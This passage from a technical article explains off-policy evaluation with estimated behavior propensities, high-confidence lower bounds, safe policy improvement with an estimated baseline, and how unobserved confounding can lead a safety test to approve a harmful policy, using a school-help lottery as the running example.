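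An analyst can also correct for luck while using the true propensity. The same paper does this by comparing true and observed treatment rates among people with equal true propensities, instead of within every combination of recorded variables. In its example, this leaves two groups to adjust instead of four. Herren and Hahn (2023), in *On true versus estimated propensity scores for treatment effect estimation*, derived exact finite-sample variances for discrete variables. These variances generally agree with the large-sample theory for ordinary weighting, but a modified estimator can benefit from knowing the true propensity. The paradox is therefore about one way of using the known probability, and it doesn't show that a school should avoid recording its lottery odds.

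The exact cancellation in the table also depends on using observed frequencies as the estimated propensities. According to *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022), a parametric propensity model that does not reproduce those frequencies leaves some of the chance variation in place.

### Experiments with sequences of decisions

*Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) tests the idea on whole trajectories. Its method, regression importance sampling, fits the behavior policy by maximum likelihood to the same log used to estimate the target policy's value. Hanna et al. knew the true behavior policy in each experiment, so they could compare the estimated weights directly with the true ones.

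One experiment used a four-by-four grid with up to 100 moves per trajectory and estimated each propensity by counting. Over 100 trials, the fitted propensities gave ordinary, weighted and doubly robust estimators a lower mean squared error than the true ones did. Propensities fitted on a separate dataset gave large errors in small samples and matched the performance of the true propensities only as the data grew. Pooling the separate data with the evaluation data reduced the error, but fitting on the evaluation data alone was still better. Adding separate data moves the fitted propensities closer to the true ones and away from the frequencies in the evaluation data, which the fit is meant to match.

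They ran 200 trials of a simulated point moving towards a goal over 20 steps. Fitted propensities again improved ordinary importance sampling, but weighted importance sampling did about equally well with fitted or true propensities, presumably because dividing by the total weight removes some of the same chance variation. They then used neural networks to estimate the policies of two simulated robots from 400 trajectories, repeating the experiment 200 times. The error fell for both robots, but the difference was not statistically significant for one of them.

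Early in training, a neural network gives low probabilities to the logged actions, so the weights are too large and the estimate is too high. Later it overfits, so the weights shrink and the estimate becomes too low. Stopping when predictive accuracy on held-out data was best did not minimize the error in the policy's estimated value. For one robot, a smaller network with worse predictive accuracy had about 25% less error.

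Another experiment let the propensity model use the trajectory's history, even though the behavior policy ignored it. The environment had five states in a row, and each trajectory had five decisions. With little data, only the model that didn't use history beat the true propensities. With enough data, a model that used the full history reduced the mean squared error to about 10⁻³¹, which is effectively rounding error. This extreme result depends on the experiment's design, in which the reward depended only on the actions. Once the weights corrected the frequencies of whole action sequences, no other source of error remained.

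### Longer histories

A two-week lottery shows why memory can improve the estimate. Suppose exactly half the pupils get help each week, but by chance 30% get it in both weeks instead of the expected 25%. A model without memory estimates a propensity of 0.5 each week, so under a policy of always helping, the pupils helped twice get a weight of 1/(0.5 × 0.5) = 4. The others get a weight of 0, so the average weight is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2, when it should be 1. A model with memory estimates a second-week propensity of 0.6 for pupils helped in the first week, because 60% of them were helped again. The weight for pupils helped twice becomes 1/(0.5 × 0.6) = 3.33, and the average is exactly 1.

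Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their argument treats fitting the behavior policy as a regression of the weighted return on chance fluctuations in the logged actions, in which only the residual contributes to the large-sample variance. A model with a longer history can detect more kinds of fluctuation, so it removes more. For ordinary importance sampling with k steps of history, n trajectories and final time T,

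mean squared error = (1/n) × Var(residual with k steps) + O( (k + 1) C^(2T) / (n^(3/2) ε²) ).

The second term, written here for rewards of fixed size, bounds the finite-sample error. The constant ε is the lowest probability that any candidate behavior model gives to an action, and C is the largest ratio of evaluation to behavior probability.

The effect of a longer history depends on the estimator. Sequential importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to the step when it is received, while marginalized importance sampling uses occupancy ratios.

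| Estimator | Large-sample variance with a longer history | Finite-sample bias |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Falls | Rises |
| Sequential importance sampling | Falls | Rises |
| Doubly robust, wrong outcome model | Falls | Rises |
| Doubly robust, correct outcome model | Unchanged | Rises |
| Marginalized importance sampling | Rises | Rises |

Marginalized weighting is the exception because it reduces variance by discarding history. Adding history back makes its ratios more variable, and with the full history they become the products used in sequential importance sampling. A doubly robust estimator with a correct outcome model gains nothing from added history, because the outcome model has already removed the variation that the history would explain.

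The theory proves only that the upper limit on bias increases, but bias itself also increased in simulations of a pole-balancing task with up to 200 steps. Across 50 repetitions, propensities estimated from longer histories reduced the error of the sequential and doubly robust estimators in large samples but increased it for the marginalized estimator. They also generally produced more bias than the true propensities did.

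These results assume that the class of candidate models contains the true behavior policy, and that every model in the class gives each action enough probability to keep the ratios below C. An extension to flexible models allows some approximation error, provided it shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). When the log records human decisions, nobody can confirm that the fitted model meets these conditions.

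### What happens to the safety guarantee

Fitted propensities break the independence that the proof of the high-confidence bound requires. In the lottery log, the weight of each helped pupil is 0.8 × 1,000 divided by the number helped, so helping one more pupil changes the weight of every other helped pupil. The largest possible weight is also no longer 4, because if only one pupil were helped, that pupil's weight would be 800.

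The estimate also becomes biased. With only 10 pupils, nobody gets help in about 11% of logs, and those logs contribute nothing for the action the new policy favours. As a result, the estimate averages 0.58 instead of 0.64. This bias is in the safe direction, but the neural-network experiments of Hanna and colleagues show that a fitted model can also make the estimate too high.

In the lottery example, we can restore a finite-sample bound by holding the list of winners fixed. The pupils' results are still independent, and the fitted weights are constants, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.07 for sampling error, compared with 0.155 when the weights use the known propensity. This argument does not carry over directly to sequences. Next week's help may depend on how a pupil responded to this week's, so fixing the later actions changes the distribution of the earlier results.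 Fitting the weights on separate data restores independence more generally, but loses the correction for chance.

A lower mean squared error doesn't by itself make a bound valid. Suppose one estimator is unbiased with a standard error of 0.043, while another is 0.03 too high on average with a standard error of 0.026. The biased estimator has about 15% less mean squared error. But if both estimators' errors are normally distributed and the analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a 95% lower bound, the biased estimator's bound falls below the true value only 69% of the time.

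Some approximate intervals remain valid. For single decisions, Hirano and colleagues prove that the estimate with fitted propensities is approximately normal in large samples, and they give a consistent estimate of its variance. In the lottery example, this gives a 95% lower bound of about 0.60, compared with 0.57 for the known propensity. Treating the fitted weights as known also gives about 0.57, which is conservative here because that calculation still includes the chance variation that fitting removes. For sequences, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2021) prove in *Importance Sampling in Reinforcement Learning with an Estimated Behavior Policy* that their estimators converge to the true value and have lower large-sample variance, but neither property guarantees 95% coverage in a log of a given size.

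The more variables are recorded, the larger the sample these intervals need. Su, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *When is the estimated propensity score better?*, studied logistic models with d variables and found that the number of people must grow at least as fast as d². Below that rate, the bias can dominate and the normal approximation fails. They also give a correction that reduces the requirement to d^(3/2). In simulations with 1,000 people and 10,000 trials, the fitted propensities did worse than the true ones with more than about 60 variables. Coverage stayed near 95%, but only because the intervals became very long. When the fitted model left out a small constant, enough to turn a propensity of 0.5 into 0.475, coverage fell well below 95%.

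Long trajectories are harder still. Zhou and colleagues' upper bound on the bias contains the factor C^T/n. If the evaluation policy is at most twice as likely as the behavior policy to take any action, then C = 2 and C^T is about a million at T = 20. A log large enough for the approximation with one decision may therefore be far too small with twenty.

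## What can be guaranteed when only the probabilities are missing?

Suppose again that the school's register records everything that influenced the teacher, so only her propensities are missing. The school can still get a guarantee for a new policy, but every method has a drawback.

| Repair | Guarantee | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Use upper confidence limits as propensities | Holds at any sample size | Most of the policy's value, over a long horizon |
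| Doubly robust and bootstrap intervals | Approximate, improving with more data | Fitted models must be accurate enough |
| Bounds that never use the behavior policy | Some hold at any sample size | Assumptions about how pupils progress and about the shape of a value function |
| Copy the teacher's estimated policy where data are thin | Limits how far the new policy can fall below the teacher's | A wide margin, and a proof with an informal step |

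### A budget for propensity error

Upper confidence limits, unlike the probabilities in a propensity model, don't have to sum to 1. If the teacher helped half of the pupils in some situation, the upper limits for help and for no help can both be 0.543. Dividing by these limits makes every weight too small, which is safe when returns are never negative because it can only lower the estimate.

The method splits the log in two. From the first half, the analyst computes a limit U(a | s) for each action in each situation, such that all the limits lie at or above the true propensities with probability at least 1 − δ₁. In the second half, each trajectory gets the weight ŵ(τ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / U(aₜ | sₜ). If the limits hold, no ŵ(τ) exceeds the correct weight w(τ), and therefore

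E[ŵ(τ)R(τ) | first half] ≤ E[w(τ)R(τ)] = V(π).

The limits come from other pupils, so the weighted returns in the second half are still independent. Hoeffding's inequality or the truncated bound then gives a lower bound on the left-hand side that holds with probability at least 1 − δ₂. This lower bound can exceed V(π) only if the limits or the concentration bound fail, so the total error rate is at most δ₁ + δ₂. Setting δ₁ and δ₂ to 2.5% each gives a 95% bound. The limits don't depend on π, so the same limits can be used for every candidate policy in a search.

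Using upper limits for the propensities shrinks the estimate more as the number of decisions grows. By Hoeffding's inequality, an observed frequency of 0.5 among 1,000 pupils has a 97.5% upper limit of 0.5 + √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.543. If the new policy always helps and the true propensity is 0.5, each decision multiplies the estimate by 0.5/0.543 = 0.92. After 20 decisions, the estimate centres on 19% of the true value, or 0.12 for a policy worth 0.6, before the allowance for sampling error.

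| Visits behind each estimate | Value left after 1 decision | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92% | 66% | 44% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 87% | 76% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 96% | 92% | 84% |

Keeping 90% of the value over 20 decisions requires about 260,000 visits to that one situation. An exact binomial limit is about 0.53, which is tighter than Hoeffding's, and would leave about 30% of the value with 1,000 visits. The exact limit helps most with rare actions. For an action taken 50 times in 1,000, it keeps about 76% of the value per decision, compared with 54% for Hoeffding's.

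These figures are for a single situation. With 100 combinations of situation and action, all the limits must hold at once, so each may fail with probability at most δ₁/100. The limit for a frequency of 0.5 then rises to 0.564, which leaves 9% after 20 decisions.

When the register is detailed, few pupils share exactly the same record. Pooling similar pupils bounds only the group's average propensity, which can be lower than an individual pupil's, so the analyst has to assume that propensities follow some learnable pattern. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) makes this assumption for single decisions. It also assumes that every propensity exceeds some floor ν, and it uses standard results on learning averages to bound the propensity error. An error of e in a propensity changes its inverse by at most e/ν², so with a floor of 0.1, an error of 0.01 can change a weight by as much as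 1. The resulting error in the estimated value is additive and vanishes as data accumulate, but any explicit bound on it depends on the assumed pattern being right.

### Doubly robust and bootstrap intervals

A doubly robust estimator loses much less to propensity error, because its outcome model has already predicted most of each result. If the analyst fits both models on separate data, the bias for a single decision is the average over situations of

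Σₐ π(a | s) × [β(a | s)/β̂(a | s) − 1] × [r(s, a) − r̂(s, a)],

where r is the true average result and r̂ the predicted one. The two errors multiply. If the true propensity is 10% above its estimate and the outcome model is 0.1 too low for the same pupils, the bias is only 0.01. To use every pupil, analysts commonly fit the models on one half of the log, compute the estimate on the other, then swap the halves and average.

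A valid confidence interval needs more than double robustness, because a bias that shrinks no faster than the standard error can keep coverage below the stated level. The product of the propensity and outcome-model errors must therefore shrink faster than n^−1/2. This holds if each error shrinks faster than n^−1/4, or if one shrinks fast enough to make up for the other. Isotonic regression converges at a rate of n^−1/3, which is too slow for ordinary weighting but fast enough here if the outcome model's error shrinks faster than n^−1/6. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* also points to estimators with multiplicative bias as a way to tolerate slowly converging propensities.

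If the outcome model stays wrong however much data is collected, the bias shrinks only as fast as the propensity error, and the usual confidence interval does not account for this bias. Even when both models converge fast enough, the theory describes only the limit of large samples. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the behavior policy dramatically affects bias and variance in finite samples. An advertiser can consider this when choosing its behavior policy, but a school analysing old registers has data from a policy it can no longer change.

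*Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) gives another approximate interval, using the bootstrap and a model of the environment instead of propensities. The method draws as many trajectories as the log contains, with replacement, and uses them to fit a model of how situations follow from earlier situations and actions. It then simulates the evaluation policy in the fitted model and records the average return. After 2,000 repetitions, the 5th percentile of the results serves as the 95% lower bound. Hanna, Stone and Niekum recommend this method when the behavior policy is unknown, for example when doctors chose the treatments.

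Resampling accounts for random variation in the data, but it repeats any systematic error in the model. Hanna and colleagues tested this in a world where an agent must steer around cliffs, drawing 100 datasets of each size. They fitted one model with linear regression, which matched the true physics, and another with squares and cubes of the position and velocity but no linear terms. As the datasets grew, the second model's bound settled at a value that was too low. They point out that a wrong model can just as easily push the bound too high, which would make it unsafe. They also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it scales with the largest possible return and is too loose to subtract from the bound.

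In mountain car, the bootstrap bounds were wrong much less often than the permitted 5%, except with very little data, such as two trajectories. Hanna and colleagues call these bounds "semi-safe" because they approximate the permitted error rate without guaranteeing it.

### Bounds that never use the behavior policy

Some methods build a confidence bound from individual transitions, each consisting of a situation s, an action a, a reward r and the next situation s′. They rely on the value function Q(s, a), which is the average future return for a pupil who is in situation s, gets action a now, and gets whatever the evaluation policy decides from then on. Future rewards count for less by a discount factor γ per step. The function must satisfy the Bellman equation

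Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ],

where a′ is drawn from the evaluation policy. The equation describes what follows an action, however the teacher came to choose it. The log supplies r and s′, and the analyst knows the evaluation policy, so the propensities never appear.

A guess at Q can be checked against the log. If it gives helped pupils in some situation a future return of 0.6, but their rewards plus the guess's own discounted values for their next situations average 0.5, the guess is off by 0.1 there. Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, turn this check into a confidence bound. Writing eᵢ for the discrepancy in transition i, they compute

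L(Q) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) eⱼ,

where xᵢ is the situation and action in transition i, and the kernel K is large when two transitions start from similar points. Simply averaging eᵢ² would not work, because one pupil's good or bad luck makes eᵢ² positive even for the true Q. Multiplying discrepancies from different pupils lets the luck average out.

The true Q has an expected loss of zero, so a concentration inequality gives a threshold λ that its measured loss exceeds with probability at most δ. The lower bound is the smallest average value at the start of a trajectory among all functions in a chosen class F with L(Q) ≤ λ. If the true Q is one of these functions, the bound can't exceed V(π), which is the true Q's average value at the start of a trajectory.

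In this version the threshold shrinks slowly. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020) note in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the interval narrows only with the fourth root of the sample size. In *Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2021) later proved a bound on √L(Q) that shrinks with the square root. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards and kernel values of at most 1, and 10,000 transitions, the newer bound lowers the largest permitted √L(Q) from 7.9 to 1.1.

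The 2021 method also assumes very little about the teacher. She may change her habits during the year, and her decisions may depend on everything that has happened so far. Transitions from the same pupil need not be independent, so each one adds to the sample size. The bound stays valid even if the log is a single transition copied n times, though it can't become tight then.

Instead of requiring knowledge of the teacher, the method makes two assumptions about the pupils. One is that the true Q belongs to F, which usually means that it is no rougher than a chosen limit. Feng and colleagues prove that without such a restriction the bounds are infinite, unless the logged situations cover every possible starting situation. They also point out that the log can't confirm the restriction, because many functions outside F fit the same transitions equally well. But if no function in F meets the threshold,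 the analyst can reject F, with at most a δ chance of doing so when F contains the true Q.

A bound can therefore be tight partly because of the assumption rather than the data. In the 2020 experiments, on a simulated pendulum and a puck on a hill, the intervals covered the true value and narrowed when the function class had fewer features. Feng and colleagues warn that a smaller class is also more likely to leave out the true function.

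Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *CoinDICE*, approach the problem through the occupancy ratios ρ(s, a) of marginalized importance weighting. The right ratios satisfy the balance condition on visits, which CoinDICE checks only for a chosen set of features φ of the situation and action:

E[ (1 − γ) φ(s₀, a₀) + ρ(s, a) × (γ φ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a)) ] = 0,

where s₀ and a₀ are the starting situation and the evaluation policy's action in it. To get an interval, the algorithm considers every slight reweighting of the logged transitions, computes the policy's value under each, and reports the lowest and highest. How far the reweighting may depart from equal weights depends on a number ξ, which is 3.84 for a 95% interval.

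The features must again be rich enough for some weighted sum of them to reproduce the true Q. If the closest sum is off by at most ε, the value that CoinDICE targets can be too high by up to 2ε but never too low. This is unsafe for a lower bound, because the error can push the bound above the true value. The main coverage theorem does not account for this error, assumes independent transitions, and holds only as the log grows without limit.

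Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version, but it is extremely conservative. If the function classes for the ratios and for Q each have a complexity (VC dimension) of 10, then with 10,000 transitions ξ would have to exceed 6,300, which would make the interval about 40 times as wide as the asymptotic one. They therefore use the asymptotic version in their experiments.

On a two-armed bandit, the method of Dai and colleagues had coverage close to the intended level over 200 repetitions, and its intervals were narrower than those from importance sampling. It also did better than importance sampling in two grid-like simulations with long trajectories. On a simulated robot arm, its coverage fell below the intended level, which they attribute to the difficulty of the optimization. For that test, they trained many neural networks on the log and used the median of their estimates as the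 true value, so the reported coverage does not account for any error the networks shared.

Wang and colleagues object that CoinDICE's optimization may not find the global optimum, and that transitions in real trajectories are rarely independent. Their own interval works with ordinary trajectories, but it assumes that the ratio of evaluation to behavior probability is known or accurately estimated, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing behavior probabilities. They also describe the 2020 kernel method as requiring independent transitions. However, the proof needs the inequality only for the true Q, and Feng and colleagues show in an appendix that it holds in that case without independence.

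All these methods are appealing because the amount of data they need does not have to grow exponentially with the horizon. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proves an error bound for an unknown behavior policy when Q is a weighted sum of d known features. Ignoring logarithms and problem-dependent constants, the amount of data needed for the bound grows in proportion to d and to the cube of the horizon.

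### When the record omits the past

The other assumption about the pupils is the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends on the past only through the recorded situation and the current action. For example, if a third week of help achieves less than the first, the recorded situation must include how many weeks of help the pupil has already had. Importance sampling doesn't require this assumption, because its weights can use propensities that depend on the whole history.

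Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, gives an example of what can happen when the property fails. An agent moves along one of two corridors that look identical. At each step it either continues or passes through a gate that puts it in a known corridor. If it continues at the first step, an unknown feature of the environment determines which corridor it enters. One corridor gives a reward of 1 at the end with probability 1/4, and the other with probability 3/4. The evaluation policy always continues, so its value is either 0.25 or 0.75.

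In a long log, most agents have passed through a gate, and the two gates are equally common, so the average reward after continuing is close to 0.5 in both environments. If a method treated the view of the corridor as the full situation, a lower bound built on the Bellman equation would settle near 0.5 with enough data, even if the policy's true value were 0.25.

Using the whole history avoids this error but requires far more data. Only episodes in which the agent never passes through a gate provide information about the environment, and with 24 steps this happens in about one logged episode in 22,000. Jajoo proves that the number of episodes needed grows as (3/2)^H with the horizon H, even for an analyst who knows both policies and both candidate environments. Telling the two environments apart with 90% reliability takes 43 logged episodes when H = 4 and 143,982 when H = 24. Seven fresh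 episodes from the evaluation policy are enough. The behavior policy takes every action with probability at least 1/6 and no hidden variable influences its choices, so neither poor overlap at single steps nor confounding explains the difficulty. Jajoo describes this as a worst case, not as typical of navigation tasks.

### Copying the teacher where data are thin

The school may not need to know a new policy's value if it can be confident that the policy is not much worse than the teacher's. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is designed to provide that confidence. It counts how often each combination of situation and action appears in the log. Where the count is below a threshold m, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the behavior policy, which this literature calls the baseline. Elsewhere, the algorithm chooses whatever looks best in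 a model fitted to the log. If the log contains only three cases of helping a pupil who is often absent, the new policy helps such pupils as often as the teacher did. A softer version allows small departures from the baseline everywhere, but smaller ones where there is less data.

The original method needs the baseline's probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace them with observed frequencies, or with equal probabilities in situations that never appear in the log. Their Theorem 3.2 starts from an algorithm that, given the true baseline, returns a policy at most ζ worse than that baseline with probability at least 1 − δ. With the estimated baseline, the loss relative to the true one is at most

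ζ + [2R_max / (1 − γ)] × √( (3|X||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / 2N )

with probability at least 1 − δ − 2δ′. Here |X||A| is the number of combinations of situation and action, N is the number of trajectories, R_max is the largest reward, and the user chooses δ′.

With 100 combinations, 10,000 trajectories, a discount factor of 0.95, rewards of at most 1 and δ′ = 0.05, the extra term is 40 × √(312/20,000), or about 5. That is a quarter of 20, the maximum value a policy can have. The permitted failure rate also rises by ten percentage points. Reducing the extra term to 0.2 would take more than 6 million trajectories. Recording more decisions per pupil doesn't reduce it, because, of these two quantities, it depends only on the number of trajectories.

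The original term ζ can be far larger. With 25 situations, four actions, δ = 0.05 and a threshold of m = 7, the formula for the known baseline gives a loss of more than 4,000 minus the improvement the fitted model predicts, which can't exceed 40. Values range from −20 to 20, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, and any confidence in the method with small counts has to come from experiments.

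The proof also has an informal step. To show that the estimated baseline performs about as well as the teacher, it compares how often each combination occurs under the teacher's policy (d_β), in the log (d_D) and under the estimated baseline (d_β̂):

‖d_β̂ − d_β‖ ≤ ‖d_β − d_D‖ + ‖d_D − d_β̂‖.

The trajectories are independent draws from the teacher's policy, so a concentration inequality bounds the distance between d_β and d_D. The inequality doesn't apply to the distance between d_D and d_β̂, because the estimated baseline was fitted to the same log. Simão and colleagues argue that this dependence is a "positive correlation" that makes this second distance smaller than it would be for an independent log, but they reuse the same bound without proving the claim.

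The claim is plausible. With one decision and one starting situation, the estimated baseline reproduces the log's frequencies exactly, so the distance is zero. Over several decisions, the log reflects chance in both the teacher's actions and the pupils' responses, and fitting the baseline accounts for the chance in the actions. In large samples, the regression argument that Zhou and colleagues used for estimated propensities supports the claim, because the fluctuation left after fitting can't vary more than the original fluctuation.

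The step remains unproved for a small log. The concentration inequality requires each trajectory to have only a small influence on the frequencies, but if only one pupil was in a certain situation, replacing that pupil can switch the estimated baseline there from always helping to never helping. The proof also applies the original guarantee to the estimated baseline as though it had been fixed before the log was collected. The slack of 5 is therefore a reasonable approximation but not yet a finite-sample guarantee.

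In experiments, the method did much better than its theory guarantees. Simão and colleagues generated random problems with 50 situations and four actions, using logs of 10 to 2,000 trajectories and repeating each setting 250,000 times. On average, the estimated baseline gave slightly better policies than the true one. They suggest that when a chance error makes the estimated baseline worse in some situation, the algorithm can learn to avoid that situation. The worst 1% of outcomes were poorer than those with the true baseline when logs were very small, but close to them with about 100 trajectories. At that size, the extra slack in the earlier example would be 50, more than the whole range of possible values.

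A harder test used a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, where the baseline scored 2.27 on average. The researchers estimated the baseline with a neural network and generated 1,000 logs of each size.

| Method | Better than baseline, 3,000 transitions | Worst 1% score below | Better than baseline, 10,000 transitions | Worst 1% score below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB, true baseline | 92.8% | 1.90 | 99.2% | 2.39 |
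| SPIBB, estimated baseline | 58.2% | 1.43 | 97.3% | 2.15 |
| Soft version, true baseline | 99.0% | 2.31 | 100% | 2.82 |
| Soft version, estimated baseline | 76.0% | 1.71 | 99.6% | 2.47 |
| Penalty for rarely seen actions, no baseline | 0.6% | −0.99 | 87.6% | 0.23 |

With 10,000 transitions, estimating the baseline's probabilities did little harm. With 3,000, the soft version failed to beat the baseline in 24% of runs, compared with 1% when the algorithm was given the true probabilities. The neural network's copy of the baseline scored only 1.47 on its own with that little data, so wherever the algorithm fell back on the copy, it followed a worse policy. Both methods that estimated the baseline were still much safer than the alternative that used no baseline. The researchers chose the thresholds by trying several in the simulator. Performance was stable over a wide range of thresholds, but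 a school would have no simulator in which to test them.

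## What do unrecorded reasons for acting do to the bound?

The repairs so far work only if the school's register contains everything that influenced both the teachers' choices and the pupils' results, and records of human decisions are rarely that complete. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, argue that this condition, called sequential ignorability, is "almost always violated" when the behavior policy is unknown. Clinicians act on how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and this information usually isn't coded in the electronic record. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay a sepsis diagnosis, and therefore the antibiotics, and can also affect whether the patient survives.

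An unobserved confounder is an unrecorded variable that influenced both the action and the outcome. It can be a trait of the patient or another decision. In *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) discuss a study of when to order blood tests, whose data left out the patients' treatments. Doctors may test the sickest patients most often, and those patients' organ-failure scores may stay high, so the log can make frequent testing look harmful.

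### Where the identity fails

When there is only one decision, each pupil has two potential outcomes: R(1), the result with help, and R(0), the result without it. The log contains only the outcome of the action taken. The value of always helping is the average of R(1) over all pupils, including those who got no help.

Consider pupils with the same recorded situation s. The nominal propensity β(a | s) is the share of them who got action a, and suppose the analyst knows it exactly. The average weighted result is

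Σₐ β(a | s) × [π(a | s) / β(a | s)] × E[R | A = a, s] = Σₐ π(a | s) × E[R(a) | A = a, s].

The propensities cancel, as they should. But the value of the new policy for these pupils is

Σₐ π(a | s) × E[R(a) | s].

The first expression averages R(a) over the pupils who got action a, while the second averages it over everyone in situation s. The two are equal if the action was independent of the potential outcomes, an assumption called ignorability. The proof in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), by Hernán and Robins, uses this assumption only once, to split the average of a product into a product of averages.

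Let U be the unobserved confounder and r(a, u) the average result of action a among pupils with U = u. Leaving s out of the notation, the error for action a is

Σᵤ r(a, u) × [Pr(u | a) − Pr(u)],

a formula that Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, derive for predictions made from treated cases. The bracket is the difference between how common u is among pupils who got action a and how common it is among all pupils. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) likewise traces the bias to this shift in the hidden variable's distribution.

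By Bayes' rule, Pr(u | a)/Pr(u) equals β(a | u)/β(a), the true propensity divided by the nominal one. Hidden confounding therefore multiplies each pupil's correct contribution by an error factor, as a badly fitted propensity model does. Unlike those from a badly fitted model, these factors average exactly 1 across pupils, so the weights still pass the check that they average 1. With several decisions, the factors from each decision multiply together.

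The error is the covariance between this factor and the potential outcome, so it is zero if U affects only the action or only the outcome. Hernán and Robins give the example of heart transplants, which surgeons allocate partly by tissue-matching genes. If those genes don't otherwise predict survival, an analyst can safely leave them out.

### A harmful policy that passes the safety test

Half the pupils at a school are motivated, but the register doesn't record motivation. The teachers notice it, and give help to 80% of the motivated pupils and 20% of the others. The help lowers the pass rate from 0.90 to 0.85 for motivated pupils and from 0.30 to 0.25 for the others, perhaps because it takes them out of ordinary lessons. A typical log of 10,000 pupils has the following numbers.

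| | Helped | Passed with help | Not helped | Passed without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 4,000 | 3,400 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Not motivated | 1,000 | 250 | 4,000 | 1,200 |
| All pupils (what the log shows) | 5,000 | 3,650 | 5,000 | 2,100 |

The school is considering a policy of helping every pupil. Its true value is 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.55. Current practice produces 5,750 passes per 10,000 pupils, a value of 0.575, so the new policy would produce about 250 fewer passes.

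The analyst sees only the last row. Half the pupils got help, so the analyst correctly estimates the nominal propensity as 0.5. Each helped pupil gets a weight of 2, and the estimated value of always helping is 3,650 × 2/10,000 = 0.73. The error of 0.18 matches the formula, since 80% of the helped pupils are motivated but only 50% of all pupils are: 0.85 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.18. Help appears to raise the pass rate from 42% to 73%, although it lowers every pupil's chance of passing by five percentage points.

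The largest weighted return is 2, so Hoeffding's 95% lower bound is 0.73 − 2√(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 0.706. The safety test compares this with the 0.575 that the teachers achieve now and approves the policy. More data make this mistake more likely:

| Pupils in the safety test | Typical 95% lower bound | Chance of approving the harmful policy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.485 | 20% |
| 250 | 0.575 | 49% |
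| 1,000 | 0.653 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.706 | almost 100% |

The test is supposed to approve a worse policy at most 5% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality holds here, but it bounds 0.73, the pass rate among pupils the teachers chose to help.

If the teachers had instead favoured the unmotivated pupils by the same margin, the estimate for always helping would be 0.37, which is too low and therefore safe. But the estimate for never helping would be 0.78, though the true value is 0.60. Coston and colleagues describe the same danger in risk assessment. If officials give protective services to the families at highest risk, doing nothing will look safer than it is, because the families left without services were at lower risk to begin with. A Seldonian algorithm's candidate search will tend to choose whichever policy the confounding makes look better than it is.

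### Two schools with the same log

At a second school, the teachers toss a coin to decide whether to help each pupil. Help raises every pupil's chance of passing from 0.42 to 0.73, and there is no confounding.

| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| How teachers choose | By motivation | By coin toss |
| Chance of passing with help | 0.85 if motivated, otherwise 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Chance of passing without help | 0.90 if motivated, otherwise 0.30 | 0.42 |
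| Logged as helped, passed | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| Logged as helped, failed | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Logged as not helped, passed | 21% | 21% |
| Logged as not helped, failed | 29% | 29% |
| True value of always helping | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The two schools produce logs with exactly the same distribution. Any procedure that uses only the log must therefore approve the policy equally often at both, although approval is right at the second school and wrong at the first. Likewise, a lower bound that is valid at the first school must stay at or below 0.55 in at least 95% of the second school's logs, although the true value there is 0.73.

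None of the usual methods can avoid this problem. The propensity model can't be improved, because 0.5 is the correct share and is perfectly calibrated. A doubly robust estimator adds an outcome model, which correctly predicts that 73% of helped pupils pass, so the estimate is again 0.73. Double robustness protects against an error in one of the two models, but here both describe the log accurately. As Namkoong and colleagues note, neither the outcome model nor the weights can correct for the confounder. Methods based on the Bellman equation also fail, because they treat the outcomes that followed logged help as typical of what help would do for anyone.

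Held-out data come from the same teachers, who favour the same kinds of pupils, so 73% of the helped pupils in the held-out half pass too. A check that the method recovers the teachers' own results would also succeed, because evaluating a policy of helping half the pupils gives every record a weight of 1 and returns the logged average of 0.575.

The two schools illustrate a general result about missing data. For a policy of always helping, the missing data are the results the unhelped pupils would have had with help. At the first school, only 20% of the unhelped pupils are motivated, so 37% of them would have passed with help. The true value is 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.55. The log contains the helped pupils' pass rate, 0.73, but has no information about the 0.37. Hernán and Robins explain that checking the assumption would mean comparing these two figures, which is logically impossible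 because nobody observed the second.

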